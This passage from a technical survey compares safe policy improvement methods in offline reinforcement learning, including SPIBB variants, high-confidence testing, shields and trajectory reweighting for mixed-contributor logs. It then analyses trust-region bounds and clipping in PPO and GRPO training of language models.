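The second guarantee, meant for the full algorithm, assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next. The average error limit at the next state and action must be less than 1/γ times the current one. Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption is often false. Suppose an action has 100 examples and leads to one of four states with equal probability. Each of those states has about 25 examples, so its error limit is twice as large. In general, n equally likely next states multiply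 the error limit by at least √n, so two next states break the assumption whenever γ is above about 0.71.

They also searched randomly generated environments for cases where the assumption held, and found none with a discount factor above 0.6. The full versions of Soft-SPIBB therefore lack the guarantee that Nadjahi and colleagues claimed for them, although they may still perform well.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by adding the first guarantee's condition as a constraint in every round. They also had to change how the learner estimates the baseline's action values. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to values from a model, but the inequality covers averages of independent samples. The corrected version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, uses averages of observed returns, which have the right expected value because a single baseline produced all the logged data.

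### How often do these methods fall below the baseline?

Laroche and colleagues ran each experiment on finite environments 100,000 times, each with a new dataset. They report the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, known as the 1% conditional value at risk. The table summarises the results on their 25-state grid. It includes a simple alternative, the reward-adjusted method (RaMDP), which subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N from the estimated reward of each action.

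| Method | All runs | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Above the baseline | Far below it, at times even with very large datasets |
| Robust planning | Worse than no protection | Too low to appear on the chart |
| RaMDP | Among the best | Below the baseline with small datasets |
| HCPI | Cautious with little data, slightly better than no protection with more | Nearly safe |
| SPIBB | Slightly behind the best | Safe, except with ten trajectories and a low threshold |
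| SPIBB variant | Among the best | Above the baseline |

These averages can also put a limit on how often a method did worse than the baseline. If the worst 1% of runs average at least as much as the baseline, then fewer than 1% of runs fell below it. The SPIBB variant therefore fell below the baseline in fewer than one run in 100 on the grid. A low average for the worst 1% doesn't show how many runs fell below the baseline, because it could come from a few disastrous runs or from many slightly bad ones.

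The results for unprotected learning support Sarafian and colleagues' argument about rare actions. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained only one or two examples of them, and the learner sometimes based its whole policy on one that happened to turn out well. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, so that no action was rare, unprotected learning became safe with 100 trajectories.

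The SPIBB variant has no guarantee, but it did better than standard SPIBB on data from the baseline. Laroche and colleagues explain that a decent baseline tends to take good actions, so the actions it rarely takes are usually worth dropping. With random data that tendency disappears, and standard SPIBB did slightly better. In Montezuma's Revenge, dropping actions seemed to ruin the policies, so the variant's advantage may not carry over to a weak or mixed baseline.

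Whether caution is worthwhile also depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues tested methods in random 50-state environments with baselines of different strengths. When the baseline was poor, unprotected learning and RaMDP did best, even in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative with small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, they judged only the SPIBB methods safe. They used "safe" loosely, since they considered a score of −0.5 still good on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the best policy is 1.

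Most of these methods depend on a setting that someone has to choose. RaMDP worked well on the grid with a penalty weight of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like unprotected learning and at 0.004 it began to ignore the goal. HCPI gave its best results with δ = 0.9, which by Laroche and colleagues' definition means accepting a 90% chance of failure. They chose these settings by comparing results in the true environment, which is impossible with only logged data.

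Scholl and colleagues compared a similar set of methods over 10,000 runs on random environments and on Wet Chicken. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions did best on average, while methods that restrict the policy did best in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. Within the SPIBB family, a new version of Soft-SPIBB that spends budget only on raising an action's probability did best, and the original SPIBB methods did worst. Soft-SPIBB performed best with δ = 1, a setting at which even a valid theorem would provide no guarantee.

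### What happens when the guarantee has to mean something?

Scholl and colleagues then repeated the Wet Chicken test with settings that made the guarantees informative. They left out SPIBB because, at its required threshold, it would return the baseline unchanged unless the log had far more than 10 million steps. They tested two forms of Adv-Soft-SPIBB, one with error limits from Hoeffding's inequality and one with limits from a bound by Maurer and Pontil that accounts for the observed variance of the returns. They also tested DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value.

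The table shows the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The baseline scored 29.5.

| Steps in the log | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Adv-Soft-SPIBB's guaranteed minimum was 21.5 throughout. Every bound held in every run. Since all the averages are above 29.5, fewer than 1% of runs fell below the baseline in any of these cases. But the worst runs barely improved on the baseline, even with up to 50,000 steps in an environment with only 125 state–action pairs.

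DUIPI did best with large logs, but its bound is not a strict guarantee. It approximates the variances, ignores correlations between errors and assumes that action values are normally distributed. In earlier tests, it also sometimes chose actions that did not appear in the log, until Scholl and colleagues added a rule against them.

Counting examples is even harder when no two states are identical. Laroche and colleagues built a version of SPIBB for neural networks that counts similar states as partial examples, weighted by their distance from the current state. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with 300 runs per setting. On logs of 10,000 steps, an ordinary deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values, averaged 0.22, and its worst 10% of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved on the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst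 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

Nadjahi and colleagues later found that Soft-SPIBB did better on the same task and was less sensitive to its setting. With each method at its best setting, the worst 10% of runs averaged more than the baseline's overall average. Neither method has a guarantee when used with a neural network. The distance measure that worked for a helicopter's position and speed also would not suit Atari game images.

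### Getting more from the same data

Since no new data are available, recent work has tried to use outside knowledge of the environment. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) considers cases where we know that several actions have the same outcome probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. The paper's version of SPIBB pools the examples from all such squares, which lets many more actions reach the threshold.

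These methods also remove actions before learning starts. If the worst possible outcome of one action is better than the best possible outcome of another, the learner can rule out the second without any data. A more thorough version proved impractical, since one solver took six hours to check a single state–action pair on a grid and another had not finished after twelve hours.

Over 1,024 runs in each of five environments, these techniques reached the same performance with up to a hundred times less data where they applied. With pooling, however, the worst runs in three environments fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB, because one wrong estimate affected many states at once. In a rock–paper–scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this problem while keeping the savings in data.

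Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within the theorem's margin. But that margin was about 2,895 in their taxi environment, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. They also give a newer formula for the threshold that no longer has 2^|S| in the logarithm, which would reduce the requirement on Laroche and colleagues' grid from 33 million examples to about 18 million.

A policy that does no worse than the baseline can still be dangerous if the baseline is. Galesloot and colleagues address this by combining SPIBB with a shield, a rule that blocks actions which are too likely to lead to disaster. They assume that someone has listed the unsafe states and the target states, and that the learner knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their method has four steps:

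1. Use the log to calculate a range for every transition probability, so that all the true values lie within their ranges with high probability.
2. For each action, calculate the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst values in those ranges and the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. Block the action if its chance of failure exceeds a chosen limit. Share the baseline's probability for blocked actions equally among the permitted ones.
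4. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline and the permitted actions.

The performance guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline, not the original one. If the shield blocks high-reward actions, the new policy can get less reward than the original baseline and still meet the guarantee.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments on each of four benchmarks. With small datasets, the shield raised both the average return and the average of the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared with large ones. The effect was largest in a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run.

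The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, and it ignores risks already taken, so the total risk can exceed the limit. With a limit of 20%, it could permit an action with a 10% risk at each of ten steps, for a total risk of 65%. A shield also needs a lot of data to be informative. On an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and three possible outcomes for each, ten examples of an action leave a margin of about ±0.69 on each outcome's probability at the paper's confidence level. When no action meets the limit, the method permits the one that comes closest and any that are nearly as good, so the safety guarantee no longer applies.

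## Do baseline guarantees survive unknown and mixed contributors?

A log of human play doesn't contain the action probabilities that high-confidence testing and SPIBB require, and it usually records many players. Most recent papers still assume one known baseline. Engelen and colleagues define the task as improving on a given behaviour policy. Galesloot and colleagues do too, but add that the learner could estimate the baseline from the dataset. Simão and colleagues worked out how much using that estimate weakens the guarantee.

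### Estimating an unknown baseline

In finite tasks, Simão and colleagues estimate each action's probability by counting how often it appears in each state, then run SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB with this estimate as the baseline.

Copying the baseline is then no longer risk-free. Suppose three of the five shortcut trips in the robot's log succeeded. The estimated baseline waits at the gate with probability 0.6, while the true baseline waits with probability 0.8. If no action reaches the threshold, SPIBB returns the estimated baseline unchanged. The estimated baseline has an expected return of 5.94, compared with 6.12 for the true baseline.

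The theorem covers this loss. Suppose a method falls short of a known baseline by at most ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ. With an estimated baseline, the possible shortfall grows to

ζ + 2R/(1−γ) × √[ (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ],

and the probability falls to 1 − δ − 2δ′. R is the largest absolute reward, N is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is a failure probability that the user sets aside for errors in the estimate.

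The proof compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, then the estimated baseline with the true one. For the first comparison, Simão and colleagues apply the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had produced the log. For the second, they bound the difference in return by R times the difference in discounted visits, which shrinks with more trajectories. Both steps include an informal argument about the dependence between the estimate and the log.

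No setting of SPIBB can reduce the extra term. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise we could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do as well as that policy. The term depends on the number of trajectories rather than the number of steps, because later states in a trajectory depend on earlier ones.

The extra term is about 16 for a log of 1,000 trajectories on the 25-state grid used to test SPIBB (γ = 0.95, R = 1, δ′ = 0.025), where every policy scores between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories, so the theorem again gives no protection at realistic log sizes.

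### How much the estimate costs in practice

Simão and colleagues first tested random environments with 50 states and near-optimal baselines, using 250,000 runs per setting. On average, SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated baseline than with the true one. They suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour good actions, and that the learner can avoid states where those errors favour bad ones. With small datasets, however, the score that 99% of runs exceeded was close to the estimated baseline's, which was well below the true baseline's. With about 100 trajectories, it was close to the equivalent score for SPIBB with the true baseline.

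The drawback is clearer in the simulated helicopter task. The true baseline scored 2.27, and each method ran on 1,000 datasets of each size. The estimated baseline was a neural network trained to predict the logged actions.

| Method | Runs above the baseline, 3,000 steps | Average score, 3,000 steps | Runs above the baseline, 10,000 steps | Average score, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated baseline alone | 0.2% | 1.47 | 3.2% | 1.88 |
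| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Reward-adjusted method | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Unprotected deep Q-network | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

With 10,000 steps, not knowing the baseline made little difference to safety. With 3,000 steps, it raised the share of runs in which SPIBB failed to beat the baseline from 7% to 42%, and from 1% to 24% for Soft-SPIBB. Both still did far better than the two methods that don't use a baseline.

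One policy produced the data in every test, so these results say nothing directly about mixed logs.

### When one policy can stand for several

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, extended the theory to mixed data. They proved that for any way of acting, even one that switches contributors between trajectories, there is a single policy that depends only on the current state and has the same expected discounted visits to every state-action pair. This holds when γ is below 1. Without discounting, it holds if the expected number of visits is finite.

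In a finite task, the discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that flow in from preceding states and actions. The contributors' pooled visits satisfy this equation. They also satisfy it when the average behaviour chooses the actions, because its probability of taking an action in a state is the pooled visits to that action divided by the pooled visits to the state. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution for each policy, so the average behaviour must have the same discounted visits, and therefore the same return, as the pooled contributors.

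This works only because the average behaviour weights contributors by their discounted visits. The plain counts that Simão and colleagues use give late steps the same weight as early ones. Equal weighting is harmless with a single policy, which behaves the same way at every visit, but it causes bias in mixed data.

Suppose an expert and a novice supply equal numbers of trajectories, and γ is 0.9. The expert reaches a door after one step and opens it, for a reward of 1. The novice reaches the same door after 11 steps and fails to open it. Their average discounted return is 0.45. A policy estimated from plain action counts opens the door half the time, and its return is only 0.30, however large the log is. If each visit is weighted by γ^t instead, the estimated policy opens the door 74% of the time and has the correct return of 0.45. Plain counts would also give the correct return if there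 were no discounting.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman point out that equal visits don't imply equal trajectories. In the earlier example with a shared second state, the log contains only two trajectories, the expert's a followed by success and the novice's b followed by failure. The average behaviour would produce all four combinations of action and outcome equally often.

This difference makes high-confidence testing unreliable if the learner uses the average behaviour's probabilities. A candidate that chooses a and then succeeds has a true return of 1. Half the logged trajectories match it, and each gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, so the test estimates a return of 2. A candidate that chooses b and then succeeds has a higher true return of 1.1, but no logged trajectory matches it, so its estimate is 0. More data would only tighten the confidence bounds around these wrong estimates.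 Thomas and colleagues avoid the overestimate by requiring a label on every trajectory.

Falling back to the baseline is also less secure when the contributors are unknown, because the baseline itself must then be estimated. *SNPL* (2025), a relative of high-confidence testing, has such a fallback. It shortlists candidates, corrects their confidence bounds for the shortlisting, and returns the baseline if none passes.

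Adv-Soft-SPIBB, the corrected method from Scholl and colleagues, loses its guarantee too, because it averages whole observed returns, which misplace credit in mixed data. SPIBB avoids this error by learning a model of single steps. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman write that its guarantee extends to mixed data without any loss. But the original proof treats what follows a well-sampled action as examples of the baseline's behaviour. In mixed data it is the behaviour of whoever took that action, so that step of the proof needs a new argument.

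### Is the average worth matching?

Suppose 5% of trajectories come from an expert who always scores 1, and the rest come from novices who always score 0. The average score is 0.05. A guarantee that a new policy will score no more than 0.1 below this average doesn't rule out any policy, because even a score of 0 satisfies it.

Staying close to the players' average behavior can also preserve bad habits. If 95% of players jump into a pit at a particular point in a game, reroute with a lower limit of 0.5 requires the new policy to jump there at least 47.5% of the time. SPIBB copies the players exactly wherever it has too few examples of the alternatives.

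Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, describe such methods as anchored to the behaviour policy. They measure the room for improvement by averaging the square of each trajectory's excess over the mean return, counting trajectories below the mean as zero. If a fraction p of trajectories score 1 and the rest score 0, this equals p(1−p)². It is 0 when all contributors are equally good and highest when one trajectory in three comes from an expert.

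A learner can respond by moving further from the average or by constructing a better one.

### Limiting which actions, not how often

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) chose the first response in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Their support limit forbids any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold ε, and lets the new policy assign any probabilities to the other actions. If the behaviour policy is random, a support limit still allows the new policy to be far from random, while a tight distance limit keeps it nearly random even when the data are good enough to learn the task.

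In the pit example, with ε = 0.01, the new policy could always step back, as 5% of players did. In the example with a shared state, the new policy could combine the novice's first action with the expert's second and earn 1.1, more than either of them earned.

Like reroute, though, a support limit doesn't account for how many times anyone has tried an action, and it lets a policy switch completely to any permitted action based on a single trial.

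Kumar and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best possible policy, not with a baseline, and prove a bound on how far it falls short. Loosening the limit on the policy's actions reduces the loss from excluding good actions, but lets the states it visits differ more from those in the data. A support limit keeps this shift finite, but their bound on it is loose. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, if the rarest reachable state makes up 0.1% of the data, the bound allows the coefficient for this shift to grow by a factor of up to 94,000.

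The BEAR algorithm checks support indirectly, by comparing a few actions from the new policy with a few from the data using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In the paper's simulations with few samples, this measure responded mainly to the range of actions, not to how often each occurred. On a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently beat an earlier method, BCQ, which often scored about the same as imitation. Replacing the measure with a KL limit gave worse results on these data, even after tuning.

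Each of those datasets came from one policy. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that limits on actions can be too conservative compared with limits on state visits when the data come from a mixture of policies. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites later work that found no significant advantage for support limits over distance limits. Choi and colleagues noted in 2026 that keeping updates near actions the data support is still a common strategy.

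### Giving better trajectories more weight

The second response changes the average. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues point out that sampling some trajectories more often is equivalent to learning from a different behaviour policy, in which the contributors who produced those trajectories have larger shares. They give trajectory i a weight proportional to exp(G_i/α), where G_i is its return, rescaled so that the worst trajectory has 0 and the best has 1.

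At α = 0.1, the value used for two of the paper's algorithms, the best trajectory gets about 22,000 times the weight of the worst. In the example with 5% expert trajectories, the expert's share of the weight rises to 99.9%, and the new average score is almost 1.

They tested this by mixing expert or medium data with data from a random policy. The table shows imitation scores, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. Imitation is the simplest test because it measures the quality of the baseline that other methods would start from.

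| Expert data | HalfCheetah, equal weights | HalfCheetah, best 10% only | HalfCheetah, return weights | Ant, equal weights | Ant, best 10% only | Ant, return weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Return weights made a large difference when 5% or 10% of the data came from an expert, and almost none at 1%. They improved imitation on 58 of the 62 datasets. They also helped the offline methods CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on the mixed datasets. They made little difference on 30 ordinary benchmark datasets, which contain more good trajectories.

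The theory behind the weights assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that a high return reflects good choices and not luck. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the learner keeps only trajectories that score above 0.8, the remaining data have an average return of 1, but only because they exclude every case where the second action gave 0. The resulting policy has an expected return of 0.5.

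The exponential weights have the same problem. If the log contains both actions equally often, its average behaviour earns 0.55. With α = 0.1, about 96% of the weight goes to the coin flip, and the reweighted baseline earns 0.50. A policy that does no worse than this baseline may therefore still do worse than the log's average behaviour. The weights still helped in three small control tasks where random actions replaced 10% of the originals, but that change adds only a little luck to the outcomes.

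Reweighting also leaves less data for estimating the baseline. If a log of 1,000 trajectories includes 50 good ones that receive nearly all the weight, the learner has in effect about 50 trajectories, and the extra margin in the theorem of Simão and colleagues becomes about 4.5 times as large. The cloning bound that Hong, Agrawal and colleagues print gets tighter as the weight concentrates on fewer trajectories, but it should get looser.

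A lucky starting point can also inflate returns. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the expected return from the starting state. Hong, Kumar and colleagues found that this worked poorly when starting states varied a lot. Their alternative, density-ratio weighting, learns a weight for each state-action pair instead of each trajectory. It maximises the weighted reward, with a penalty when the weight entering a state differs from the weight leaving it, so that the weighted data resemble what a single policy could produce. A KL penalty limits reliance on a few rare examples.

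Density-ratio weighting outperformed equal weights across 72 imbalanced datasets, with three runs on each. When trajectories began in similar states, density-ratio weighting alone did not beat trajectory weights. When trajectories began in varied states, it beat every alternative tested. It also works on fragments of trajectories, such as games that players abandoned. Hong, Kumar and colleagues state that they have no theoretical guarantee for it.

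If each trajectory is labeled with its contributor, the learner can choose a baseline more cautiously. It can pick the best contributor using half of the trajectories and measure that contributor's return on the other half, as high-confidence testing does with its candidates.

### What each method promises

The table compares the main methods. Simão and colleagues note that high-confidence testing has one advantage for neural networks, which is that its guarantee also covers tasks with infinitely many states, while SPIBB's covers only tasks with finitely many.

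| | TRPO | PPO | Reroute | High-confidence testing | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No loss of return, for the idealised procedure only | None | Improvement if the estimated ranking of actions is correct | Return of at least a chosen minimum, or no new policy | Loss of at most ζ |
| Compared with | The previous policy | The previous policy | The behaviour policy, or the average behaviour of a pooled log | Any chosen level, such as the baseline's return | The policy that collected the data |
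| Confidence | None stated; assumes exact advantages | None | None | 1 − δ for a single test | 1 − δ, but a small ζ needs millions of examples per action |
| Must know | Old policy's probabilities and exact advantages | Old policy's probabilities and estimated advantages | Behaviour probabilities, which it can estimate, and the ranking of actions | The probability of every logged action | Baseline probabilities and action counts |
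| With unlabelled mixed data | Must treat an estimated average as the old policy | Must treat an estimated average as the old policy | Uses an estimated average; wrong credit can reverse the ranking | Estimates can be badly biased | Larger margin; needs discounted counts and a further step in the proof |
| With neural networks | Works, without the guarantee | Works | Works, but nothing ensures a correct ranking | Guarantee holds, but long tasks need too much data | Works with approximate counts, without the guarantee |
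| When data are thin | Still updates | Still updates | Still updates, within fixed ratios | Keeps the baseline | Copies the baseline's probability for that action |

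## How does the problem appear in training language models?

Developers use PPO and its variants to train language models, often on text that the current model did not write. If a slightly different copy or an older version of the model wrote the text, the software can record the probability that model gave each word. These probabilities are usually missing when the text comes from a stronger model or a person, as they were for the crowdsourced Atari players.

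### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The reward arrives when the answer is complete. For maths problems, it is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, with no discounting.

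Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that needs no value network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The original version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, but several later studies skip this step. Every token receives the advantage of its whole answer, and PPO's clipped objective then applies to each token's probability ratio. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient of this objective.

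### Where the mismatch comes from

Even a newly generated answer may not come from exactly the policy being trained. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that one program generates answers quickly while another calculates the updates. The two programs round numbers and order additions differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. The difference can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the token goes through. The paper gives an example in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other.

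A language model trains on answers written by its older versions when generation and training run at the same time, or when the learner makes several updates on one batch. This is the same as reusing data from known past policies.

A stronger model or a person may write solutions very unlike the current model's, and the dataset rarely includes the author's probability of writing them. Even when the author is another model, it may divide text into different tokens, which makes its probabilities hard to compare with the current model's.

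### Error bounds for long answers

TRPO's original bound doesn't cover undiscounted answers, so Li and colleagues bound the surrogate's error for answers of T tokens with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest total variation distance at any token between the policy that wrote the answers and the policy being trained. As in TRPO's proof, an error at token t requires the two policies to have diverged earlier, which happens with probability at most (t − 1)ε. Summing the errors over all tokens gives a bound of 2T(T − 1)ε².

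If δ is the largest D_KL(sampling‖trained) at any token, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of T(T − 1)δ. For T = 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, although the maximum reward for an answer is 1.

Li and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. First, because KL divergences add up along an answer, they apply Pinsker's inequality to the sum, so the possible difference in text grows with the square root of t instead of t. Second, they limit the difference at any point to the total variation between the policies' distributions over whole answers. In the table, K and W are the KL divergence and total variation over whole answers. The example sets δ = 0.0001, K = 0.01, ε = 0.005 and W = 0.05.

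| Bound | Formula | Value at 4,096 tokens | What would bring it below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, from KL | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | δ below 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| KL added up to each token | (4/3) × T^1.5 × δ | 35.0 | δ below 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL over whole answers | 2T × √(δK) | 8.2 | K below 0.00015, with the same δ |
| Total variation over whole answers | 4TεW | 4.1 | W below 0.012, with the same ε |

In this example, Li and colleagues' best bound is four times the maximum reward, although they call their guarantee "non-vacuous". With a total variation of 0.05 over whole answers, the expected reward can change by at most 0.05. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain above 4.1, which is more than 80 times the largest possible gain.

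Even when the bound is below 1, improvement is guaranteed only if the surrogate gain exceeds the bound. If the surrogate is accurate, it predicts a gain of at most W, which exceeds the bound of 4TεW only when ε is below 1/(4T). At 4,096 tokens, the update could move no more than 0.006 percentage points of probability at any token.

Qi and colleagues derive the same classical bound and a second one, which they describe as tighter for long answers. The second bound's penalty is four times the largest absolute reward, multiplied by the total variation summed over an average answer. The surrogate gain can never exceed half of this penalty, so the second bound can't guarantee an improvement from any update.

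### Leaving out whole answers

Li and colleagues' algorithm, Trust Region Masking, discards an answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. They argue that clipping single tokens isn't enough. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.001 in the writing program but has 0.9 in the training program. Its ratio is 900, and if the answer was wrong, PPO's objective leaves that ratio unclipped, so the token dominates the update because of a numerical accident. (Li and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001.)

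The algorithm's guarantee requires every text that the sampling policy could produce to respect the limit, so if the algorithm discards even one answer, the bound doesn't apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe masking, the step that discards answers, as both a check on the requirement and a way to remove answers with extreme ratios. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, but any rate below 100% means that the requirement has failed. They also give a bound that drops the requirement. Its penalty includes the share of rejected answers, so at 70% acceptance the surrogate gain would have to exceed 0.3 to guarantee improvement.

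Their experiments used a limit of 0.05, which is 500 times the δ in the example. With the same K, the bound from KL over whole answers would be about 183, so the theorem doesn't explain the good results. When Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems, masking kept the two programs' probabilities close and the model continued to improve. The probabilities differed more with PPO's clipping than with importance weights alone.

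Masking also discards long answers more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit at random, masking keeps about 90% of 1,000-token answers but only 66% of 4,096-token answers. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the deviation over the answer to reduce this bias.

### Too strict on rare tokens, too lenient on common ones

Qi and colleagues object to using the ratio to measure change. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, far outside PPO's usual range, even though the probability rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the range.

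The DPPO algorithm keeps PPO's one-sided rule but measures distance by the estimated divergence between the two policies. Once this estimate passes a limit, DPPO stops pushing the token's probability further. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which avoids storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

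Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 maths problems that the starting model could solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew until performance collapsed. With DPPO, the gap stayed small and the model solved nearly all the problems.

The limit must also be measured from the policy that sampled the answers. The surrogate averages over those answers, so the theory requires the new policy to stay close to the sampling policy. Many implementations instead recompute the old model's probabilities in the training program and limit changes from those, which does not control the gap between the recomputed policy and the sampling policy. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, training collapsed. They also report that using the probabilities recorded during sampling reduces the computation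 needed for training by about 25%.

They traced most of the instability to at most 0.5% of the updates, those that reduced the probability of a token in a below-average answer by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking these updates stabilised an otherwise unrestricted method, but blocking only reductions of more than 80 points did not. PPO's losses in Montezuma's Revenge also seemed to come from abandoning common, useful actions.

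Training was also faster without clipping limits on rare tokens (those with a probability below 0.1). Removing only the lower limit sped up training at first, but the model's answers later lost their variety and its performance dropped.

### Why the opposite worry can also be right

Sarafian and colleagues warn that PPO can raise the probability of rare actions too much, while Qi and colleagues object that it keeps the probability of rare tokens too low. These criticisms concern different errors. One error arises when an update changes which states the policy visits, and it depends on how much probability the update moves. The other comes from poor value estimates and depends on the squared change in probability divided by the old probability, which is the variance factor behind the improvement penalty.

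In the two token examples, the common token loses about 190 times as much probability as the rare one gains. But the rare token has the higher variance factor, 0.098 compared with 0.036, so its change is riskier by that measure.

Collecting new data reduces the second risk. Suppose one lucky answer makes a useless token look valuable, and an update raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.001. The policy will then sample the token about 100 times as often in the same context, and the rewards for those answers can correct the mistake. A fixed log gains no new answers, so training on one may need a limit that is needlessly strict in ordinary GRPO.

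A limit on the ratio's second moment, or average squared value, is a compromise between these positions. The second moment is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, one of several replacements for PPO's rule that *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* considers. If the learner checks only the sampled token's ratio r, a limit on (r − 1)² is equivalent to a limit on |r − 1|, so PPO's rule doesn't change. The paper's "atomic" version multiplies (r − 1)² by the token's old probability, which gives exactly the variance factor.

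With a limit of 0.04 on that factor, a token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0021. PPO's usual clip stops pushing it up at 0.00012, while a limit of 0.2 on the absolute change would let it reach about 0.2. In the paper's maths and coding tests, the atomic version did better than the single-ratio version for every divergence. The best combination was the atomic version with KL divergence in TRPO's direction, not chi-squared.

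### Training on stale answers

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests which part of GRPO makes it work on older answers by removing the parts one at a time. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and varied how old the answers were. Removing the importance weights made almost no difference, but training collapsed when they removed clipping as well. Removing the weights means replacing them with 1, which probably changes little because clipping stops most of them from moving far outside the range 0.8 to 1.2.

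They then left out the weights and widened the clip range to between 0.4 and 3. Training became faster and stayed stable, except in a test where every answer came from the initial model. There, settings that learned faster were less stable. This fits the explanation that rare actions are more dangerous when no new data arrive.

Clipping didn't help in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the main problem was numerical mismatch rather than old answers. So Yao and colleagues' finding doesn't show that PPO's clip protects well against every kind of mismatch.

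An example from Yao and colleagues shows that a policy can converge on a worse action because it is more common in the data, which clipping can't fix. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the policy that produced the data chose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. Without importance weights, the push towards each action equals its frequency in the data times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second action and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the third, so the policy converges on the second action even though the third has a higher reward.

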